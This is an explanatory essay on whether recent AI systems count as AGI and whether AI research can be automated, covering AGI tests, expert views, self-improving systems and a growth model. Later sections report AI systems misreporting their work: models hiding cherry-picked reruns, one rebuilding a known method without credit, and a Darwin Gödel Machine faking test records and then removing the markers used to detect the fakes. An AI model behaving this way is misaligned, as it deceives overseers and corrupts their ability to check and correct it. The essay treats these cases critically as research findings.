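Reliability is another difficulty. Huxiu cites an estimate that Astra has a 50 per cent chance of completing tasks of about 12 hours, but an 80 per cent chance only on tasks of 70 minutes. If mistakes occurred at a steady rate, a 50 per cent chance at 12 hours would imply an 80 per cent chance at nearly four hours. The much shorter figure suggests that Astra finishes some very long jobs and fails at some short ones. An employer who can't tell in advance which jobs it will fail has to check all of its work.

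Running a business also takes judgment that these tests barely measure. Huxiu describes a San Francisco shop managed by an AI system that fell behind on rent, approved leave requests too readily and lost $62,000 in its first four months. One badly run shop proves little, since many new businesses lose money under human managers. But nothing OpenAI has published comes close to showing that Astra outperforms people at most paid work.

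The standard is open to dispute. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that the economic value of a task depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. The same machine could therefore pass in one country and fail in another, or pass after the law changes, without becoming more intelligent.

### Seventy years of proposed tests

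The AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, compared Astra with a long list of tests that people have proposed since Turing. It began by conceding that the field has no generally accepted test. Some of the proposals are ordinary benchmarks, and others describe things that a person could do:

- In the Lovelace Test, a machine has to create something that its designers cannot explain from their knowledge of how they built it.
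- In the Coffee Test, which the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested, a robot enters a house it has never seen and makes a cup of coffee.
- In the Robot Student Test, a machine enrols at a university, takes the same classes as everyone else and earns a degree.
- The Employment Test, by the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, asks how many of the jobs that people do for a living a machine could do acceptably.

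For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the society listed only evidence from earlier GPT models, not tests of Astra itself. That is probably good enough for the imitation game, which GPT-4.5 had already won. The society added that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on several other proposed aspects of intelligence. Some of these evaluations were impossible at the time of the comparison, because making coffee requires a body and earning a degree takes longer than the one week Astra had been available.

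The society also warned against combining the achievements of different systems. OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem within days of Brockman's remarks, but a stronger internal model found the proof, and Astra only helped formalize and verify it.

### Ten tasks and ten abilities

One entry on the society's list comes from a bet. At the end of 2024 Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, chose ten tasks and disagreed about whether AI would be able to do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. Brundage thought it would. Seven of the tasks are things that an ordinary person or a competent professional can do:

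1. Watch a new film and explain the plot, the characters and their motives.
2. Do the same for a new novel.
3. Learn almost any new video game within hours.
4. Write short biographies without making anything up.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases.
6. Produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a customer who isn't an expert.
7. Translate mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

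The other three are to write a Pulitzer-worthy book, write an Oscar-worthy screenplay, and make a Nobel-worthy scientific discovery.

On the day of Astra's release, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that, as far as he knew, no AI had done any of the ten tasks. That judgment already looked too strict. Astra's results on unfamiliar games are good evidence for the third task, though commercial games are far more complicated than ARC Prize's games. The formal proofs of late 2026 are even better evidence for the seventh, though the bet requires a system that can handle arbitrary proofs, not just a few famous ones.

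Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks describe superintelligence rather than AGI. The pass mark of eight supports this objection, because only seven of the tasks are ordinary. A machine that did all seven perfectly would still have to write a prize-winning book or screenplay, or make a Nobel-level discovery. Almost no human could pass. Eight successes would be strong evidence of general intelligence, as Marcus and Brundage intended, but a system could fall well short of eight and still match the median person.

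Marcus also contributed to a standard closer to the human level. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and many colleagues, defines AGI as AI that matches a well-educated adult's range of abilities and skill. It divides human intelligence into ten areas worth up to 10 points each. The areas come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which Fortune (2026) describes as the most empirically validated model of human cognition. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 57 per cent.

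GPT-5's total combines very different results. It got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but only 4 out of 10 for visual processing and 0 for storing long-term memories. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and Astra would surely do better in several areas, including reasoning about unfamiliar problems, where GPT-5 got 7. The memory score is harder to raise because engineers have only partly solved the problem of lasting learning. A model with full marks in the other nine areas would score 90 per cent and still be like an employee who arrives every morning with no memory of the job. An average is a poor test for AGI if lacking one ability can make the others much less useful.

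### Moravec's paradox

Most of these tests take place on a screen, where machines have always had an advantage. Moravec, the roboticist who compared the retina with a computer program, wrote in 1988 that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. He attributed this contrast, now known as Moravec's paradox, to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so these skills are highly refined and feel effortless. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, and people find it hard partly because they are not very good at it.

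Training on data has added another reason, because far less data exists for robots than for language models. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens of text, which would take a person some 86,000 years to read at 250 words a minute without a break. Open X-Embodiment, a collection that many robotics laboratories assembled in 2023, contains about a million recorded robot movements, or less than eight months of recordings if each lasts 20 seconds. Companies have since collected much more, and robots can also practise in simulations and learn from videos of people.

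Robots are nevertheless improving. BMW and Mercedes-Benz have tried humanoid robots in their factories, for jobs such as carrying and loading parts. These jobs are narrow, and they demand great reliability. If a robot handled 500 parts in a shift and succeeded 96 per cent of the time, it would still fail 20 times, so somebody would have to be there to step in. Wozniak's Coffee Test is harder in another way, because every kitchen is different and nobody can prepare the robot for a particular one.

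Because no robot can yet do all the physical work that people do, Astra is not AGI by Dettmers's definition. The lack of such robots is weaker evidence that Astra fails OpenAI's definition, which requires "most" valuable work and doesn't specify whether that includes physical work.

### Who disagrees about facts, and who about words?

Experts give very different verdicts on AGI. The table lists the main ones, together with what each person seems to require.

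| Who? | Has AGI arrived? | What do they require? |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Yes, by 2023 | An open-ended range of tasks |
| Brockman and Huang | Yes, or about now | They did not specify |
| Bach | No | Learning and reasoning better than people do, from far less data |
| Goertzel | No | Creativity, among other things |
| Marcus | No | Reliable performance in open-ended situations |
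| Chollet and ARC Prize | Not on the present evidence | Learning any human skill as efficiently as a person |
| Legg | About an even chance by 2028 | The cognitive tasks that people can typically do |
| Hassabis | Forecast for around 2030 | The full range of human cognitive abilities |

In a 2023 essay, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued that language models were already general because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that predicting the next word is a special task because it requires knowledge of the world as well as grammar. He suggests that a machine that has mastered language can go on to almost anything else. In people, language and other kinds of thinking are separate, since some patients who lose their language after brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess, but he thinks language models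 have no such division. Critics mostly accept that the models have a very wide range but deny that this is enough for general intelligence.

Bach's objection is also mainly about the definition, since he judges a system by how little it has to read and compute. If Astra's enormous training disqualifies it, then a machine that did every human job better than people would not qualify either if it had learned those jobs in the same wasteful way.

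Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularize the term AGI, has used Astra and found that it did nothing he couldn't do himself, though it worked faster. Goertzel has been an AI researcher for decades, so this is high praise if the standard is the median human. He also complains that the model lacks a creative spark, which is at least partly a question of fact. The new construction in the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is evidence against that complaint as a claim about AI in general, though not necessarily as a claim about Astra.

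Marcus's doubts are the easiest to test. He called Astra impressive and felt vindicated that it builds symbolic models of its surroundings, as he had long argued AI should. But he considers its robustness the key question. He expects it to do best where a program can check the answers and to have many problems with open-ended work. The large difference between the lengths of task that Astra completes 50 per cent and 80 per cent of the time is consistent with this. A few years of use in ordinary jobs should show whether he is right.

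Chollet has long been sceptical of language models. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, recalls his remark that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. That claim is harder to defend now that language models have mastered three versions of his test. ARC Prize has kept its definition of AGI and is looking for tasks where people still learn better than models, which is reasonable. Mike Knoop, its other co-founder, wrote after Astra's release that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

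Shane Legg proposed the term "artificial general intelligence" as a book title in the early 2000s, though it later turned out that the physicist Mark Gubrud had used it in 1997. For more than a decade, Legg has put the chance of AGI by 2028 at about 50 per cent. His standard for AGI is close to median human ability.

Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg and others, has forecast AGI for around 2030. His date is similar to Legg's, but the two men are predicting very different things. Hassabis has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Nearly everyone alive would fail that test, and a machine could meet Legg's standard for AGI years before passing it.

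People have different thresholds in mind for AGI, so their disagreement over whether it has arrived doesn't prove that it hasn't. Huxiu argues that it does, because the dispute would have ended if a machine had crossed the threshold. Marcus and Brundage, by contrast, wrote down their tasks and a deadline, so one of them will have to admit by the end of 2027 that he was wrong.

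## AI systems as AI researchers: can the design work be automated?

AI systems already write much of the code behind their successors. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that nearly everyone he met at the leading laboratories now codes entirely through AI. If human designers can't reach general intelligence by themselves, AI systems might be able to complete the design work.

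The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic version of this idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, which could in turn design an even better one. Good concluded that "the intelligence of man would be left far behind", a line quoted in CSET's *When AI Builds AI*.

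Good's argument doesn't show how people would build the first such machine, how large each improvement would be, or how long it would take. But a system that is good at AI research could help design an AGI even if it doesn't surpass people at everything.

### A machine that proves its own improvements

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber worked out an exact design for a self-improving machine, the Gödel machine. It runs two programs side by side. One acts in the world, and the other searches for proofs about the machine, starting from axioms that describe its hardware, its code, its surroundings and the reward it should maximize. If the searcher proves that a rewrite of the machine's code would earn more expected reward than continuing to search for a better one, the machine makes it. The rewrite may change any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

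If the axioms are true, the machine never makes a change that is expected to leave it worse off. But requiring a proof of this for every change makes the design impractical. Suppose a rewrite would make a language model learn faster. To prove this, the machine would need axioms that describe the text the model will encounter, and it would have to reason about billions of steps of arithmetic. An engineer would instead train the model with and without the rewrite and compare the results.

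Even with suitable axioms, the search for proofs runs into the combinatorial explosion, as it does in AIXItl. Gödel's incompleteness theorem also means that some helpful rewrites can't be proved helpful. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff pointed out that a machine that acts only on proofs can't easily approve a successor that reasons as powerfully as it does, since it can't prove that its own kind of reasoning is sound.

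### Testing instead of proving

Two systems from 2025 used tests instead of proofs. Users of Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve supply a working program, mark the parts that may change and write a second program that scores the results. A language model reads some earlier versions with their scores and proposes an edit. The scoring program runs the new version, and the best versions go into a database used to build the next prompts.

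The Darwin Gödel Machine, by Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues, applies a similar method to its own code. It began as a simple coding agent built around a language model. The agent reads records of its failures, rewrites part of itself and takes a programming test. Versions that still work go into an archive, and later versions can branch from any of them, because a mediocre version sometimes leads to a very good one.

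| System | What it improved | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers | 48 multiplications instead of 49 |
| AlphaEvolve | A kernel used to train Google's Gemini models | 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1% |
| AlphaEvolve | Scheduling in Google's data centres | Recovered 0.7% of computing capacity |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its score on SWE-bench (real software bugs) | From 20% to 50% |
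| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its score on Polyglot (exercises in several languages) | From 14.2% to 30.7% |

AlphaEvolve improved the training of the models it depends on, but only slightly, because the kernel it sped up accounted for roughly a twentieth of the training time. The Darwin Gödel Machine's gains were much larger, but it improved only the harness around its language model and left the model unchanged. The gains came from better tools for viewing and editing files and from trying several solutions.

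Later agents have worked on training itself. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an agent that spent two days trying about 700 changes to the training code for a small language model. About 20 of them helped, and together they cut the training time by about 11 per cent. In a public contest to train a similar model as fast as possible, 77 records reduced the time from 45 minutes to 1.4, but AI systems are credited in only four of the recent ones. When the company Prime Intellect gave newer models a similar task without internet access, none produced a fundamentally new method.

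### Can a model invent a training method?

Tuning existing code is only part of AI research, so Epoch AI tested whether models could come up with a new idea and make it work. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) looked for a recent human invention that the models had never seen, asked the models to invent something as good, and compared the gains.

The human invention was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced. Developers who train a model on programming problems usually give it a single reward for each attempt. If a 500-token program fails, the model learns that something was wrong, but not which tokens caused the failure. Yet the computer often produces an error message, for example that the program tried to read the eleventh item in a list of ten. With SDPO, the model processes its attempt again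 with this message in view. It gives a lower probability to the tokens that caused the error, and training moves the original model towards these new probabilities. The model therefore learns from every token and needs no stronger model as a teacher.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access. They had to think of an idea, program it, run the experiments, interpret the results and decide what to try next.

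On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain. But it slowed training, and part of the gain came from rerunning the method until it got a lucky result. After correcting for both, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15 per cent, and even that seemed to come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models oversold their work. They had repeated nearly identical training runs, and reporting only the best of such runs makes a useless method look good. With ordinary random variation, the best of 20 runs will on average be almost two standard deviations above the mean. The models' reasoning shows that they knew this. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's report didn't mention its reruns.

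By the time Epoch AI had finished, two newer models were available, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Their training data probably included the SDPO paper, so their task was to recall and implement a known method. They did better than the older models, but neither matched the original result. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. In a separate test, Fable 5 also fell short when it was given the text of the paper, which suggests that having the idea was not the only difficulty.

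Owen and Bye answer the question in their title with "not yet", which seems right for these models. But the comparison is a little unfair to the models. Epoch AI picked SDPO from a whole field's work after it had succeeded, and most human researchers with 3,000 GPU-hours wouldn't have invented anything as good. We also can't tell from a single invention how often the models would succeed on other problems.

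### Six days on an open question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research with no score to improve. They took the research questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for the model and additional money for GPUs. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resembles its training data. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would submissions to a leading conference.

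The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing GPU servers and ran hundreds of experiments. Kirgis et al. had surveyed colleagues beforehand, and most had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. But the papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents came up with hypotheses similar to the ones the human authors had started with, but gave up on good ideas after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents spent less than half of their model budgets. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults as the human experts, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways on one of the questions.

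This is a small study, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. But other evidence for automated research is weaker than it sounds. Clune (2026) reports in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* that a paper written entirely by a system called The AI Scientist passed the first round of review at a workshop. Kirgis and colleagues note that the system had entered three papers and only one passed. The workshop accepted 70 per cent of submissions, so about two of three average human papers would be expected to get in.

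AI companies report more success inside their own laboratories. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Sol post-trained Luna with fairly vague instructions. This is real AI development, but it involves applying known methods, which is what the agents in both experiments did best.

People working with AI are also getting faster. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that people who used Fable 5 to speed up a training script took about 4.4 hours to get as far as others did in eight hours with Opus 4.6, a model released a few months earlier.

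### Does each improvement make the next one easier?

If AI eventually takes over the research, progress might speed up without limit, or it might slow down as good ideas become harder to find. A simple model shows what the outcome depends on.

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work a fixed set of chips can do, and let S be the total research effort so far. Each doubling of S yields r doublings of A, so A is proportional to S^r. If AI systems do all the research on those same chips, doubling A also doubles the research done each month.

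To double A, S has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore requires 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the last, but the work goes twice as fast, so it takes 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long.

Each doubling takes about 35 per cent longer than the one before if r = 0.7, and about 11 per cent less time if r = 1.2. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
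|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 16 months | 12 months | 11 months |
| Fifth doubling | 39 months | 12 months | 8 months |
| Tenth doubling | 14 years | 12 months | 4 months |
| All ten, a 1,024-fold gain | 54 years | 10 years | 6 years |

If r stayed at 1.2, the doublings would get so short that infinitely many would fit into about nine years. In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) prove more generally that capability can become infinite in a finite time only if its rate of growth rises more than proportionally with capability. In the simple model, this happens exactly when r is above 1. Nothing physical becomes infinite, and Jafari and colleagues also calculate how power, memory and bandwidth cap the rate of improvement. Genewein and colleagues expect such limits to turn the curve into an S shape, but they think nobody knows when growth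 would start to slow.

Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated r at slightly above 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for AI software, with a central value of 1.2.

The range is wide because nobody has good records of research effort. As a crude substitute, we can assume that effort has grown as fast as the computing used for the largest training runs, which Genewein and colleagues put at about fourfold a year, or two doublings. They cite estimates that algorithms have become three to six times as efficient each year, or 1.6 to 2.6 doublings. Dividing these by the two doublings of effort gives an r of 0.8 at the lower rate and 1.3 at the higher one, so we can't determine from the available data which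 column of the table applies.

### What could stop the loop

The model assumes that research speeds up as fast as software does, but researchers also need chips for experiments. A laboratory that could suddenly run a million AI researchers would still have the same number of chips for them to share. If research therefore speeds up only with the square root of A, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the last. Even with r = 1.2, each doubling takes 26 per cent longer than the last, so progress slows down. It would speed up only if r were above 2.

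One reply is that better algorithms also reduce the computing needed to train test models for experiments. This helps with small experiments, but the benefits of some improvements appear only at large scale. For today's agents, the shortage of computing is not yet the main problem. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that compute is not the bottleneck, and the agents in a study by Kirgis and colleagues left much of their money unspent. If agents' research judgment improved, chips would become the scarcer resource.

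Chip production is slower to respond, because a plant takes years to build however good its designers are, and AI chips are already scarce. If a fifth of the time needed for a new generation of AI goes to physical work that can't be sped up, automating everything else can make the cycle at most five times as fast. A loop that improves only software avoids this delay. The brain runs on 20 watts, which suggests that present software and chips leave a lot of room for improvement. But that room is finite, and r would presumably fall as it ran out.

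The need for reliable evaluation is the most serious obstacle because it already affects every system described here. A loop that keeps whatever scores best will also keep anything that gets a high score by exploiting flaws in the test. One version of the Darwin Gödel Machine faked a record of software tests it had never run. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded the system for not faking its use of tools, another version removed the markers they used to detect the fakes. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a similar mixture of real progress and cheating in a contest to train an image classifier quickly.

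Checking gets harder when most ideas are bad. Suppose an AI system reports 100 improvements, of which five are real, and a reviewer judges each one correctly 90 per cent of the time. The reviewer will accept about 4.5 real improvements and 9.5 false ones, so about two thirds of the accepted changes are useless. Repeating the tests on new data removes many of these mistakes but takes computing power. If people have to do the checking, they become the slowest part of the research.

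Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if AI reviewers can recognize good research, developers could use the reviewers' verdicts to train AI systems to do better research. But both papers in the study were bad, so it is unclear whether the reviewers can tell good research from bad or simply reject everything.

General intelligence is especially hard to score. AlphaEvolve could score algorithms by counting their multiplications, but no accepted test measures how well a system would handle tasks that nobody has thought of yet. A loop that optimizes existing benchmarks might produce a system that does well only on those benchmarks. People could keep adding new tests, as ARC Prize does, but then the loop can't go faster than people can invent tests.

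### Would people still have designed it?

Turing's loosest sense of design was a search in which people try candidates and keep the better ones. AlphaEvolve fits this sense well, except that programs produce and score the candidates. People still decide what counts as better. They also wrote the parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine's search that the system can't change.

The human share of the work may become very small. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says that people now make a single-digit percentage of the decisions about the direction of its research. But counting decisions is a misleading way to measure human influence, since one choice about what to reward can matter more than many choices about how to earn the reward. If people chose the goal and the tests, an AGI that met the goal and passed the tests would still be their design in Turing's sense, even if nobody understood how it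 worked.

That would change if the system also replaced the goal or the tests. The version that removed the markers did this on a small scale, but Zhang and colleagues could see what had happened and reject it. If a loop did the same unnoticed and still produced a general intelligence, people would have caused that intelligence without designing it.
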